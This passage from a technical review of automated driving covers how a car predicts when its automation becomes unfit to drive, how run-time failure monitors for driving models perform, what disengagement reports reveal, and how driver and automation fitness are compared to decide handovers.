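The automation counts as fit if the score is at or above a threshold. De Campos and colleagues defined three thresholds. The baseline for the pragmatic threshold, 3.76, is the availability that the prototype reported. For the conservative threshold, 4.95, they assumed that the automation would perform worse than usual, and for the optimistic threshold, 1.99, they assumed that it would perform better. The table applies the formula to some examples.

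| Conditions | Score | Conservative (4.95) | Pragmatic (3.76) | Optimistic (1.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing adverse | 5.00 | fit | fit | fit |
| Light rain | 5 × 0.83 = 4.15 | unfit | fit | fit |
| Roadworks | 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 | unfit | unfit | fit |
| Light rain and roadworks | 5 × 0.83 × 0.75 = 3.11 | unfit | unfit | fit |
| Sharp curve in heavy rain | 5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.88 | unfit | unfit | unfit |
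| Roundabout | 5 × 0 = 0 | unfit | unfit | unfit |

Roadworks miss the pragmatic threshold by only 0.01, which suggests that the researchers chose the threshold to exclude them. At this threshold, the score works like a checklist despite its fine gradations. Roadworks, heavy rain, a sharp curve or any condition with a coefficient of 0 is enough to make the automation unfit, as is light rain with slow traffic. An intersection, ambiguous markings and missing left and right markings never change the result, even if they all occur together in light rain, when the score is still about 3.87.

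Multiplying the coefficients also assumes that each condition reduces fitness by the same proportion regardless of the other conditions. This may be wrong for rain at roadworks, where water can hide the difference between old and new lane markings. The researchers had only 20 hours of mostly dry driving, so they had little data on such combinations.

Mano and colleagues had planned for a lower score to mean more overrides and shutdowns per hour. In the finished system, however, the researchers tuned the coefficients to reproduce when automation was available, so a score of 3.75 does not correspond to any rate of failure.

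### From a score to a number of seconds

The software stores road features in 10-metre segments, so it can calculate a score for every segment of the planned route. It finds the distance to the first point where the automation changes from fit to unfit, or from unfit to fit, and the distance from there to the next change. It then uses the estimated speed to convert both distances into times.

Imagine a car travelling at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) on a dry rural road. There is an intersection 1 km ahead, a 1.5 km stretch of roadworks starting 3 km ahead, and a roundabout 8 km ahead. The software predicts that the car will slow to 50 km/h at the roadworks.

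| Threshold | First stretch that scores too low | Time to unfitness |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Intersection at 1 km (score 4.90) | 40 s |
| Pragmatic | Roadworks at 3 km (score 3.75) | 120 s |
| Optimistic | Roundabout at 8 km (score 0) | 368 s |

At the pragmatic threshold, the driver would have two minutes before she had to take over. The roadworks take 108 seconds to drive through, after which the automation would be fit again. The software also picks the condition with the lowest coefficient, here the roadworks, as the reason for the change.

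On the same road, the time to unfitness ranges from 40 seconds to more than six minutes depending only on the threshold. According to Connected Automated Driving, MEDIATOR intended each prediction to include a most likely, a best-case and a worst-case value. Using three thresholds is one way to produce such a range, but a car still needs a rule for choosing among the three when it decides who should drive.

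### The road trial

To test the system, De Campos and colleagues chose a second route with motorway, rural and town sections. They first collected 16 hours of data there and used the data in a simulation to refine the design. Seven employees of the companies involved then drove the route for 70 hours in total, usually for two hours at a time. The drivers were aged 27 to 58, six were men, and all were used to driving prototypes.

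When the system predicted that automation would be available, it was right 99.2% of the time (precision), and it correctly identified 99.6% of the available cases (recall), which gives an F1 score of 0.994. For unavailable automation, precision was 98.8%, recall was 97.5% and the F1 score was 0.981. The most worrying errors are the 2.5% of unavailable cases that the system predicted as available, because the driver would expect help and not get it. The figures imply that automation was available about three quarters of the time, so always predicting "available" would have been right in about 75% of cases.

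The researchers warn that their repeated corrections to the stored route data, which fixed errors in the map matching and the labels, may explain the high accuracy. The test therefore shows how well the method works on a route that engineers have checked by hand. On an unchecked road, a roundabout missing from the map would still count as a fit stretch until the car was almost there.

The system also had no weather or traffic information on the road, so the researchers could evaluate those inputs only in the simulation. The road trial therefore left out the coefficients for light rain, heavy rain and congestion. It relied mainly on the road layout, lane markings and roadworks, most of which stay the same from day to day, so it did not test the kind of prediction a driver needs in a sudden downpour.

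Predictions of time were less accurate than predictions of place. De Campos and colleagues compared the first time estimate for each stretch with how long the car took to reach the change. Most estimates were within 20 seconds, and all were within about 60. Stretches lasted from a few seconds to 10 minutes, and the longer ones had larger errors. Much of the error probably came from differences between expected and actual speed, since the locations of most changes were already stored. If the system expects to cover 3 km at 90 km/h but the car averages 75 km/h, the journey takes 144 seconds instead of 120.

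An early error of 20 seconds does little harm if the system corrects it in time. The software kept updating its estimates as the car approached each change, and the drivers considered them very accurate. But the published errors are for the first estimate in each stretch. The driver depends most on the estimate about half a minute before the change, when an error of 20 seconds would use up most of the time she has left.

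The prototype notified drivers 30 seconds before it predicted that automation would end. Drivers switched the automation off with a median of 20 to 25 seconds remaining, about 5 to 10 seconds after the notification. Results were similar at roadworks and at other limits of the operational design domain. De Campos and colleagues conclude that there was enough time for a safe and smooth handover. That conclusion is reasonable for these drivers, but they were supervising a Level 2 system and had instructions to test the prototype. An owner who is reading while a Level 3 system drives might respond much later.

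Drivers also used Pilot Assist on 87% of the motorway distance where it was available. The researchers take this as a sign that the system encourages people to use automation, but they don't report how much the same drivers used Pilot Assist without the system. People who develop driver assistance for a living might have used it just as much.

### Available is not the same as safe

A more basic limitation is that the system learned to predict only whether Pilot Assist would be available. De Campos and colleagues define good performance more broadly, as automation that is available, comfortable for the driver and working in the traffic conditions its designers intended. The F1 scores measure only how well the system predicted availability, which depends largely on whether Pilot Assist can detect the lane. If Pilot Assist follows the wrong marking with high detection confidence, it remains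 available, and a perfect predictor of availability would rate that stretch of road as fit for automation.

The researchers ruled out urban roads using their own judgement, because judging by availability would have given the wrong answer. This shows they knew that Pilot Assist can be available where it drives badly. The same could be true on other roads, and their data would not necessarily reveal it.

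Predicting availability is still useful for warning the driver. A Level 2 driver who knows that the steering will stop in 30 seconds can prepare for the change, however well the automation steers until then. According to CORDIS, the MEDIATOR prototypes used the output to display the time left until the next change in automation level. But to decide whether the driver or the automation is fitter to drive, the car needs an estimate of how well the automation will perform, which availability does not provide.

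### What an override measures

Overrides can reveal mistakes that the automation has missed, but their number depends on the driver as well as the automation. In the simulator study by Borowsky and colleagues, drivers with a secondary task switched off the automation because of a hazard about half as often as drivers without a secondary task. The automation was the same in both cases, but on a scale based on overrides it would have looked almost twice as fit when drivers were distracted.

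When drivers watch less closely, they correct fewer errors, and the automation appears better. This bias is dangerous in a system that compares the driver with the automation. Cautious drivers make the automation appear worse by overriding it in situations it would have handled. A fair comparison would need drivers who are known to be watching, and a driver monitor could help establish that.

Predictions can also distort the count of degraded automation events. In the road trial, drivers switched off the automation after a notification that it was about to become unfit. If engineers later used those deactivations as evidence of degraded automation, the prediction would appear correct even on stretches where Pilot Assist would have worked without difficulty. To avoid this, they would have to exclude deactivations that followed a notification, or collect data with the notifications turned off.

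Crashes are a less subjective measure, but they are too rare to be useful in a trial of this size. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that demonstrating a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles. At an average of 80 km/h, 70 hours of driving would cover only about 3,500 miles.

### Disengagement counts in California

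The best-known public record of overrides and shutdowns comes from California, which in 2014 began requiring companies that test automated cars to report every "disengagement". The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation when the technology failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. This is close to MEDIATOR's definition, except that it leaves out crashes, so the reports' strengths and weaknesses are relevant to any fitness scale based on similar events.

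Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on Californian roads in the year to November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The reports leave out systems below Level 3, simulations, private roads and testing in other states. They also leave out cars operating under deployment permits, so a company's miles can disappear from the record when its cars become good enough for commercial service.

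The department warns that the reports are not meant for comparing companies. The table gives an invented example of why. Each company drives one million miles, and company B has half as many disengagements per mile as company A on both types of road.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway miles | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Motorway disengagements | 90 | 5 |
| City miles | 100,000 | 900,000 |
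| City disengagements | 100 | 450 |
| Total disengagements | 190 | 455 |

Company B has the better system but more than twice as many disengagements, because it tests mostly in cities. Lin and colleagues call this a domain mismatch. They describe three other problems: a disengagement is not the same as a lack of safety, a count means little without the number of opportunities for the event, and companies may differ in what they record.

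The lowest disengagement rate any company reported for 2019 was 76 per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that testing a finished system is likely to produce a different rate from testing a new component. It adds that the public data do not include the underlying cause of a failure, which a company could find in its own logs.

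The reports' lack of detail is a bigger problem than their lack of comparability for predicting where automation will become unfit. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) criticised the reports for lacking information on where and when disengagements happened, and proposed maps of interventions instead. Such a map would be close to what Automation State Estimation needs, because it would link failures to particular stretches of road. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an analysis of the reports from 2017 to 2021, which found that they were very repetitive and often lacked enough detail to reconstruct what had happened.

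California has now abandoned disengagement reports. On 28 April 2026 it adopted rules that instead require companies to report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine deactivations. The industry had opposed a plan to expand the reports.

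A company testing with a driver on board now has to report a takeover only if it was a response to a malfunction or degradation that prevented the automation from driving reliably. This rule excludes many irrelevant events, but it may also exclude useful ones. A driver who takes over as a precaution may have spotted an error the automation missed, and the company has to decide whether that was a system failure. MEDIATOR's definition would count the event simply because the automation's actions seemed wrong to the driver.

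The new reports should be more useful for studying the factors involved in failures. The January 2026 draft rules from California DMV (2026) require monthly reports with the time of each failure, its cause and its coordinates to four decimal places. Those coordinates are precise to about 11 metres from north to south, close to the 10-metre segments in the Swedish trial. The listed causes include weather, construction, software, hardware and other road users. Under the draft, the reporting requirement starts 120 days after the rules take effect. TÜV Rheinland's *USA* gives the effective date as 28 April, so if the final text kept that delay, reporting began on 26 August 2026.

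Hard braking may be the most informative of the new measures, because it depends neither on a test driver's judgement nor on the automation detecting its own fault. A company has to report braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second if the braking slows the car by 3 metres per second or more on a road with a limit of at least 35 mph. Braking hard for a child is good driving, so the number of events alone is a weak measure of the automation's fitness. But the draft also requires the company to report what the automation was braking for, and one of the options is "no recognized object". A cluster of those reports at one location would be a reason to lower the automation's score there, even if no driver had ever overridden it.

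## Can the automation notice its own errors while driving?

A map can show roadworks minutes ahead, but a car needs a run-time monitor to catch camera errors, such as detecting a tar seam as a lane marking or missing a pedestrian in a dark coat. This software checks the automation during the drive and estimates whether it is making an error or is about to make one. MEDIATOR planned to combine these estimates with weather and traffic forecasts, but Automation State Estimation, the system it tested on the road, relied mainly on what was known about the route.

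A monitor usually works from the same sensor data as the automation. Whatever misleads the automation may therefore mislead the monitor as well.

### How run-time monitors work

A disagreement monitor compares the outputs of two sensors or two models doing the same task and gives an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. *Arguing Machines* (2017) describes a Tesla Model S in which a second neural network calculated a steering angle alongside the first generation of Autopilot. A display showed both angles and notified the driver when they disagreed. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022), a doctoral thesis written in cooperation with BMW, reports that this method predicted Autopilot's disengagements five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy.

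The alarm does not show which system is wrong, and there is no alarm if both follow the same false lane marking. Kuhn adds that the method needs two structurally different models that both drive well, and that their outputs are not guaranteed to differ when it matters. A cheaper version uses parts the car may already have. It can compare the two cameras of a stereo pair, or check the object detector against the software that tracks objects over time. For example, a lorry the tracker has followed for three seconds should not vanish from a single image.

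Uncertainty monitors repeat a calculation and measure how much the answers vary. In Monte Carlo dropout, the software runs the same image through one network many times, switching off random parts of the network each time. A deep ensemble uses several networks, often five, each trained from a different starting point. If the networks' estimates of the distance to the car ahead range from 22 to 55 metres, rather than from 29 to 31, the monitor reports high uncertainty. Kuhn cites a driving-simulator test in which dropout predicted 73% of crashes three seconds ahead.

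Other monitors check for unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far the sensor data, or the network's internal representation of it, is from the training data. Some use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as a novelty score. Kuhn describes a small radio-controlled car that used this method to detect every new building it entered, and slowed down in response. Roads are harder because they resemble each other more than building interiors do, and the novelty may be a single object in the lane.

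Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger. A car may drive safely past a kind of shopfront that was absent from its training data and then misjudge an ordinary junction.

Learned failure predictors are trained on past failures, so their results do not depend on how confident the automation is. Engineers train a classifier to distinguish recordings of drives that ended in a failure from recordings of drives that did not. In the car, the classifier uses images, the vehicle's movements or its planned path to estimate the probability of a failure in the next few seconds. It may miss failures unlike any in the recordings.

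### Why a wrong answer can come with high confidence

Suppose a network has to classify an object as a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian. It gives each class a raw score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Raw scores of 5, 1 and 0 give the first class about 98%. If the object is a horse, all three answers are wrong, but the percentages still add up to 100, and one class may still get nearly 100%. The percentage depends only on how far the top score lies above the others, so it isn't the probability that the answer is right.

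Calibration is how closely a network's reported confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated network is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a constant that engineers choose using data with known answers. Dividing the scores above by 2 lowers the 98% to 82%. Temperature scaling makes the network less overconfident on average, but it corrects no mistakes because the network's answers stay the same.

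The correction also works only in conditions like those in the data used to choose the constant. Kuhn points out that a model will fail on a class it has never seen, however well engineers have trained or calibrated it. Repeating the calculation may not help either. If no training image contained an overturned lorry, five networks trained on those images may all classify the road as clear, and the small spread between their outputs will wrongly suggest certainty.

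### Learning from past failures

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) of ETH Zurich presented an early failure predictor. They divided about 150,000 driving sequences, recorded in Switzerland by a car-mounted camera, into three equal parts. They trained one network on the first part to calculate steering and speed from camera images, and another on the second part to predict whether the first network would fail within the next two seconds. They tested both on the third part. The networks need separate training data because a driving network makes unusually few errors on the data it was trained on, so a predictor trained on the same data would underestimate how often the driving network fails.

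Hecker and colleagues counted a failure whenever the network's steering or speed differed from the human driver's by more than a set amount. They then calculated how much safer driving would be if a person took over for the quarter of the time their predictor rated riskiest, rather than at regular intervals. By their measure, safety was 154% higher when a failure meant an error of at least 10 degrees or 5 km/h, but only 19% higher with limits of 5 degrees and 2 km/h. The predictor also did better than an uncertainty score based on dropout.

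Differing from the human driver is a weak definition of failure, though. Many of the failures occurred at intersections, partly because the network had no information about the route. If the network went straight where the driver turned left, that counted as a failure even if both choices were safe.

Kuhn used disengagements instead. BMW's prototypes had driven on city roads and motorways around Munich for six months, and the recordings contained 2,549 disengagements, some by a safety driver and some by the car's own safety system. Kuhn took the ten seconds before each disengagement and an equal number of ten-second sequences from undisturbed driving, about 14 hours in total.

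Three networks each calculated a probability of failure, and Kuhn averaged the results.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vehicle movements (speed, steering angle, acceleration, turning rate) | 78.8% |
| Planned paths | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 85.1% |
| All three combined | 89.1% |

Planned paths were more useful than vehicle movements for early warnings, but movements were slightly better in the last three seconds before a disengagement. Even seven seconds ahead, the combined system predicted over 86% of disengagements with a false positive rate below 15%. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State* (2022) describes an earlier version that did not use planned paths. It was more than 85% accurate seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate of 20%.

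Many takeover experiments have given drivers seven seconds to take over, so this looks like enough warning for a handover. But half of Kuhn's sequences ended in a disengagement, a far higher share than in normal driving. If the automation disengages once an hour, that hour contains one ten-second stretch before the disengagement and 359 ordinary ones. If Kuhn's rates applied to whole stretches, the system would probably flag the stretch before the disengagement, but also about 54 of the ordinary ones.

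A further limitation is that the camera network learned to detect generally challenging situations, such as crowded intersections, according to the paper's summary. It is therefore more like a detector of factors that make driving difficult than of errors. It may flag every crowded intersection, including those that the automation handles well.

### Monitors for end-to-end driving models

Many recent driving systems are end-to-end models, in which one large network turns sensor data directly into a planned path. The network's internal data are hard to interpret, but they include separate representations of other road users, the car's own movement and the road. Several monitors from 2025 and 2026 check these data for signs of trouble.

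Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, present a monitor called the Structured Representation Probe. It gives each element in the driving model's internal data a risk score, s, and combines the scores of all N elements:

combined score = log[(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_N)) ÷ N]

This formula prevents harmless elements from lowering the overall score too much when one element is dangerous. If nine vehicles score 0 and one cyclist scores 5, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the formula gives about 2.8. The monitor then converts the result to a number between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold.

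Liang, Lou and colleagues tested the probe in a simulator on three driving models. It had to predict, up to two seconds ahead, whether the car would collide, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route. The table uses a threshold that allows false alarms in at most 5% of ordinary time steps. The published average warning time counts missed failures as zero, so the last column divides it by the share of failures caught to give the average for those failures.

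| Driving model | Area under the curve | Failures caught in advance | Average warning when caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.83 | 50% | 1.4 s |
| UniAD | 0.87 | 73% | 1.6 s |
| VAD | 0.85 | 71% | 1.7 s |

These results are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds using the test routes. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the probe caught 44% of failures on DriveTransformer. A simpler method, which measures how abruptly the car's plans and controls change, caught 60%.

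*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a monitor that predicts whether a planned path would bring the car within one metre of another road user in the next three seconds. The paper calls this a collision, although in the recordings of real driving a human drove and no collision occurred. The better version of the monitor combines the planner's internal data with the distances between the planned path and the predicted paths of other road users. Its area under the curve was 0.90 to 0.91 on four planners.

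Generic uncertainty did much worse. Xiong and colleagues tried Monte Carlo dropout on only one planner, where the area was 0.64 on real recordings and 0.50, no better than guessing, in simulated dangerous scenes. One reason may be that the method measures the spread of planned paths, which can be wide when the planner alternates between two safe paths and zero when it produces the same dangerous path every time.

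Novelty scores can fail as badly. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) measured how unfamiliar VAD's internal data were and compared these scores with its planning failures. The area under the curve was 0.50 for camera data and 0.53 for VAD's overhead representation of the scene. The same approach reached 0.73 for LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes. Novelty scores may therefore help detect misread lanes but not bad plans.

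Advani and colleagues also tested whether a monitor needs access to the model's internal data. They trained one monitor on VAD's internal planning data and another on the car's movements, the navigation command and the planned path, which are all available outside the network. Both monitors predicted when the plan would differ from a human driver's path by more than two metres on average. The monitor with internal data scored 0.87 and the one without it scored 0.92. Combining them brought no improvement. For plans that came within a metre of another road user, both scored only about 0.70.

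The Structured Representation Probe outperformed methods based on the planned path, which seems to conflict with this finding, but most of those methods were not trained to predict failures. When Liang, Lou and colleagues trained a classifier on changes in the plans and controls, the probe's advantage in average warning time shrank to 0.01 and 0.03 seconds on two of the three models. Internal data may therefore add little when engineers make good use of the outputs. That would help suppliers who, like MEDIATOR's engineers, have no access to the automation's internal data.

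A monitor can also score well by recognising situations where errors are common, without detecting the errors themselves. Advani and colleagues found that the navigation command alone predicted errors in the car's final direction with an area under the curve of 0.80, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance, because they had mostly learned to recognise turns.

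Two other designs use different evidence. *EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor that calculates a single collision risk for the next few seconds from detected objects, their predicted movements, and the car's planned path and control commands. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a monitor for vision-language-action models, which generate both a path and a written description of the intended manoeuvre. The monitor checks whether the two match. If the text describes stopping for a pedestrian but the path continues at full speed, the mismatch indicates an error. The check can fail if the model has missed the pedestrian, because the text and the path may still match.

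### Missed failures and needless alarms

Xiong and colleagues measured the trade-off between detection and false alarms by counting separate alarms, as a driver would, instead of time steps. Their better monitor detected 34% to 54% of the collision episodes, depending on the planner, at a rate of one false alarm every two minutes. At one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. A driver on a half-hour commute would get 15 false alarms at the first setting and 60 at the second.

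Neither would be acceptable as a takeover request. The researchers could not test a more realistic rate, such as one false alarm an hour, because their test set contained only 50 minutes of driving. The planners are also research models whose plans led to a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds, so the figures do not apply directly to cars on sale.

As with driver monitoring, the tolerable number of false alarms depends on the car's response. If p is the probability of a failure, an alarm is worth giving when

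p × harm of a missed failure > (1 − p) × harm of a needless alarm

The car should respond when p, the estimated probability of a failure, exceeds 1% if a missed failure is 99 times as harmful as a needless alarm, or 20% if it is only four times as harmful. This rule assumes that p is well calibrated, but often it isn't. Liang, Lou and colleagues warn that their scores are not comparable between driving models, so engineers would have to set a separate threshold for each model.

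Warning time also limits the choice of response. The probe gives an average warning of 1.4 to 1.7 seconds, but in Zhang and colleagues' baseline, drivers need an average of 2.15 seconds for an urgent takeover. A takeover request at that point would leave the driver too little time to deal with the problem.

Automatic braking makes better use of such a short warning. When Xiong and colleagues connected their monitor to the brakes of a simulated car driven by UniAD, the collision rate in scenes designed to be dangerous fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. Braking almost eliminated collisions with stationary objects, but the car still crashed in 55.6% of the scenes with a vehicle approaching from the front, where stopping does not remove the danger. Because every scene was dangerous, the experiment could not measure how often the car would brake unnecessarily.

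### The driver's reaction as a marker

The driver may notice an error that every monitor has missed. Her clearest reaction is to override the automation, and Kuhn uses each intervention by a safety driver as a ready-made label for training a failure predictor. An override comes too late for a planned handover, so a car could also check for earlier reactions, such as a sudden glance at the road, a foot moving towards the brake or a tense face.

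In MEDIATOR's driving simulator research with 81 participants, facial expressions indicated discomfort across the group, but not reliably for individuals. The two findings are compatible. If people pressed their lips together in 30% of uncomfortable moments and 20% of comfortable ones, a large study would easily detect the difference. But even if half of all moments were uncomfortable, pressed lips would mean discomfort only 60% of the time.

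Even a perfect detector of driver discomfort would give false alarms if used to detect automation errors, because a driver may dislike late braking that is safe or feel uneasy about the weather. Ahlström and colleagues write that a car can sometimes predict discomfort several minutes ahead, for example when approaching harsh weather or a traffic jam. They also warn that discomfort can lead drivers to take unnecessary or unexpected actions. An uneasy driver might grab the wheel while the automation is driving well. It makes sense for the car to respond to discomfort by explaining what it is doing or driving more gently, and to treat discomfort as evidence of an error only when another monitor also gives an alarm.

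A driver who is reading may not see the automation's error and so may not react to it. Driver reactions are least useful as a marker at Level 3, where the driver also gives the car the least help in other ways.

### Do drivers notice silent failures?

When the automation fails without a warning, the driver has to notice the problem before she can take over. *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) compared a silent failure with an obvious one in a simulated Level 3 car. Participants did a word-search puzzle on a clipboard while the car drove on a motorway. In the silent failure, the turn signals did not appear on the car's screens during an overtaking manoeuvre. In the obvious one, a ransomware message filled the central screen and demanded £200. The car did not request a takeover in either case, but participants could take control at any time.

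Six of 32 drivers (19%) took over after the silent failure and nine of 33 (27%) after the ransomware message. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a real difference. The message had a clearer effect on the puzzle, which 32 drivers resumed after the silent failure but only 24 after the message. Nobody took over in a comparison drive without a failure.

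These figures do not show how many drivers would notice a steering error. Neither failure changed how the car drove, so a driver could notice the problem and sensibly leave the automation on. Taking over could be the worse choice, since one participant crashed about four seconds after the ransomware message appeared. An announced steering failure would also come with an explicit request to take control, unlike a ransomware message. Payre and colleagues measured whether drivers took over and how long they then drove manually, but not how quickly they reacted.

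*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* classifies steering failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. It examines drivers' steering responses across a wide range of these times, with and without additional mental load, whereas earlier experiments had covered only a few scenarios. The range matters because the same response can be safe in one failure and disastrous in another. If a car is 1.5 metres from the edge of the road and drifts towards it at 0.3 metres per second, the driver has five seconds to respond. At 1 metre per second, she has 1.5 seconds, which is less than the average urgent takeover takes even with an alarm.

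The statistical model in that work also includes variation between drivers and within each driver's responses. It uses this variation to simulate the outcomes of possible failures and estimate how many of the slowest responses would come too late. The results may still be too favorable, because participants who experience many failures in an hour learn to expect them.

### Errors that self-assessment cannot catch

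A monitor is weakest when the automation has not detected the hazard. Xiong and colleagues found that 10.6% to 20.7% of the collisions in their data involved an object that the planner had not detected. In one simulated scene, UniAD failed to detect a bus directly ahead, the monitor predicted no crash, and the car hit the bus. The monitor did catch some collisions with undetected objects, perhaps because the rest of the scene looked risky. But at the same false-alarm rate, the version that used only internal data caught a smaller share of these collisions than of collisions with detected objects, and this was true for all four planners.

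Even perfect self-monitoring by the automation would leave the driver too little time to take over if the first sign of an error came a second before a crash.

At Level 2, the driver is supposed to catch what the monitor misses. As a rough illustration, suppose a monitor catches half of all errors and the driver notices the rest as often as drivers identified hazards in Borowsky and colleagues' simulator study. That probability was 0.91 without a secondary task and 0.54 with one, so the share of errors that go unnoticed would rise from about 5% to 23%. The real shares could be higher, because a pedestrian in dark clothing is hard for both the camera and the driver to see.

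At Level 3, a driver who is reading cannot catch the errors that the automation fails to notice. The car needs a second source of information that does not miss the same things as the first, such as a radar that can trigger the brakes when the camera has detected nothing. If the manufacturer cannot provide one, it is safer to restrict the automation to roads and speeds at which an undetected object is unlikely.

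## How are the two sets of markers combined to decide who should drive?

Once a car has estimates of both driver fitness and automation fitness, it needs a rule for acting on them. Such rules grew out of adaptive automation, in which the division of work between a person and a machine changes during the task. The trigger for a change can be a critical event, such as an engine fire in an aircraft or roadworks ahead of a car. It can also be a drop in the operator's performance, a physiological sign such as a change in heart rate, or a model's prediction that the operator will soon have too much or too little to do.

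Performance triggers act only after performance has fallen. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* that physiological triggers can come earlier but are less reliable signs of a person's mental state. They tested whether people's ratings of their own state could serve as a trigger instead. In a simulation of air traffic control, 204 participants worked with automation that handled all but six of 30 conflicts between aircraft. Participants resolved fewer of the missed conflicts after reporting more fatigue or a higher workload than was usual for them. But an earlier study by the same group found no effect of workload, so it is uncertain which states make good triggers.

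The same trigger can also justify either more or less automation. More automation can help an overloaded operator cope, but less may keep her better prepared for when it fails. In the experiment, people were faster to resolve conflicts the automation had missed when it only highlighted possible conflicts than when it resolved them itself.

Inagaki's 2003 chapter on adaptive automation, which van Nes and colleagues cite, has the subtitle "Sharing and trading of control". Control is traded when the driver and the automation take turns driving, and shared when both act at once. Either way, one of them needs final authority when they disagree. Deciding which one is difficult in a car that monitors its driver, because they may disagree about whether the driver is fit to decide.

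### The Fitness Plane

Van Nes and colleagues' Driver/Automation Fitness Plane plots driver fitness horizontally and automation fitness vertically. Both axes run from fit to unfit, so the car's position moves right as the driver gets tired and up as rain obscures the camera. On each axis, a minus sign shows where performance is partly degraded, and an exclamation mark shows where the driver or the automation is unfit.

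The corners represent the four combinations of fitness described earlier. The driver and the automation are both fit in the lower left, the "green zone", and neither is fit in the upper right, the "red zone". Only the driver is fit in the upper left, and only the automation is fit in the lower right.

The minus signs are useful because they allow responses other than a handover. Corrective actions are meant to restore the driver's fitness, for example by directing her eyes back to the road, while preventive actions are meant to stop it from declining, for example by giving a bored driver something to do. For a driver distracted by a phone call, van Nes and colleagues suggest prompts that gradually become more intrusive, because cutting off the call at once would be safe but would infuriate her.

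The third dimension, driving context, reflects a 2005 model by the psychologist Ray Fuller, in which errors occur when the task's demands exceed the driver's capability. A drowsy driver can therefore become unfit to drive when she reaches roadworks, even if she is no drowsier than before.

The plane helps frame the problem but does not yet provide a rule for deciding who should drive. Van Nes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to define the exact markers. It is also unclear how to compare a slightly drowsy driver with slightly uncertain automation, since eyelid closure and confidence in lane detection have no common unit.

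### Comparing times

MEDIATOR expressed both the driver's and the automation's fitness as times, as SWOV explains in its summary of the project's work on driver markers. The four measures are the driver's time to fitness and time to unfitness, and the same two for the automation. This puts both kinds of fitness in a common unit, seconds. It also suits the decision because preparing a driver for a handover takes time, as Connected Automated Driving notes, so comparing only present fitness would come too late.

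In its simplest form, the condition for a planned takeover is:

time to automation unfitness ≥ time to driver fitness + margin

In this example, roadworks are predicted to make the automation unfit in 90 seconds. The margin has to cover errors in that prediction and the time the driver needs to complete the manoeuvre. Most first estimates in De Campos and colleagues' road trial were within 20 seconds of the actual time, and Liang, Calvert and van Lint's review found an average buffer of 6 seconds after the driver's first input, so the margin is 26 seconds. The driver's times in the table are invented, except that three minutes is roughly how long lane keeping took to recover after sleep in Wörle and colleagues' simulator study.

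| What the driver is doing | Time to driver fitness | With margin | Latest moment for the takeover request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 3 s | 29 s | 61 s from now |
| Typing on a laptop | 12 s | 38 s | 52 s from now |
| Sleeping | 180 s | 206 s | 116 s ago |

If the driver is asleep, it is already too late for a planned takeover. The car therefore has to continuously compare her readiness with the time left before she must take over, and limit what she does accordingly. With 90 seconds left, she can go on typing, but the car should not let her fall asleep. For this reason, Van Nes and colleagues propose showing drivers the time budget and keeping them on standby whenever it is too uncertain how long the automation can keep driving.

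When a driver becomes tired while driving manually, the decision depends on whether the automation will be available before she is unfit to drive. If she will be unfit in ten minutes and the automation will be available in four, she can drive until it takes over. If she will be unfit in four minutes and the automation won't be available for ten, she needs to stop for a rest before it becomes available.

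### The decision as a Markov decision process

The comparison shows whether there is enough time for a takeover, but not what to do if the driver ignores the request or whether a handover that would only add comfort is worth the disturbance. Researchers at TU Delft modelled these choices as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of decisions with partly random results.

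The model has four parts: the possible states, the available actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to each other state, and a reward for each step. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant from the past. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The best policy has the highest expected value of

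r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If γ is 0.97, a reward 20 steps ahead counts for about 54% of its value.

*Optimizing driving entity switching of semi-automated vehicles under automation degradation* (Bakos) applied this to a simulated car with only two modes, manual driving and Level 4. The state has 11 variables.

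| Variables | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Driver's time to fitness and to unfitness | Number of time steps |
| Automation's time to fitness and to unfitness | Number of time steps |
| Driver's other activity | None, or one of two kinds that delay a takeover |
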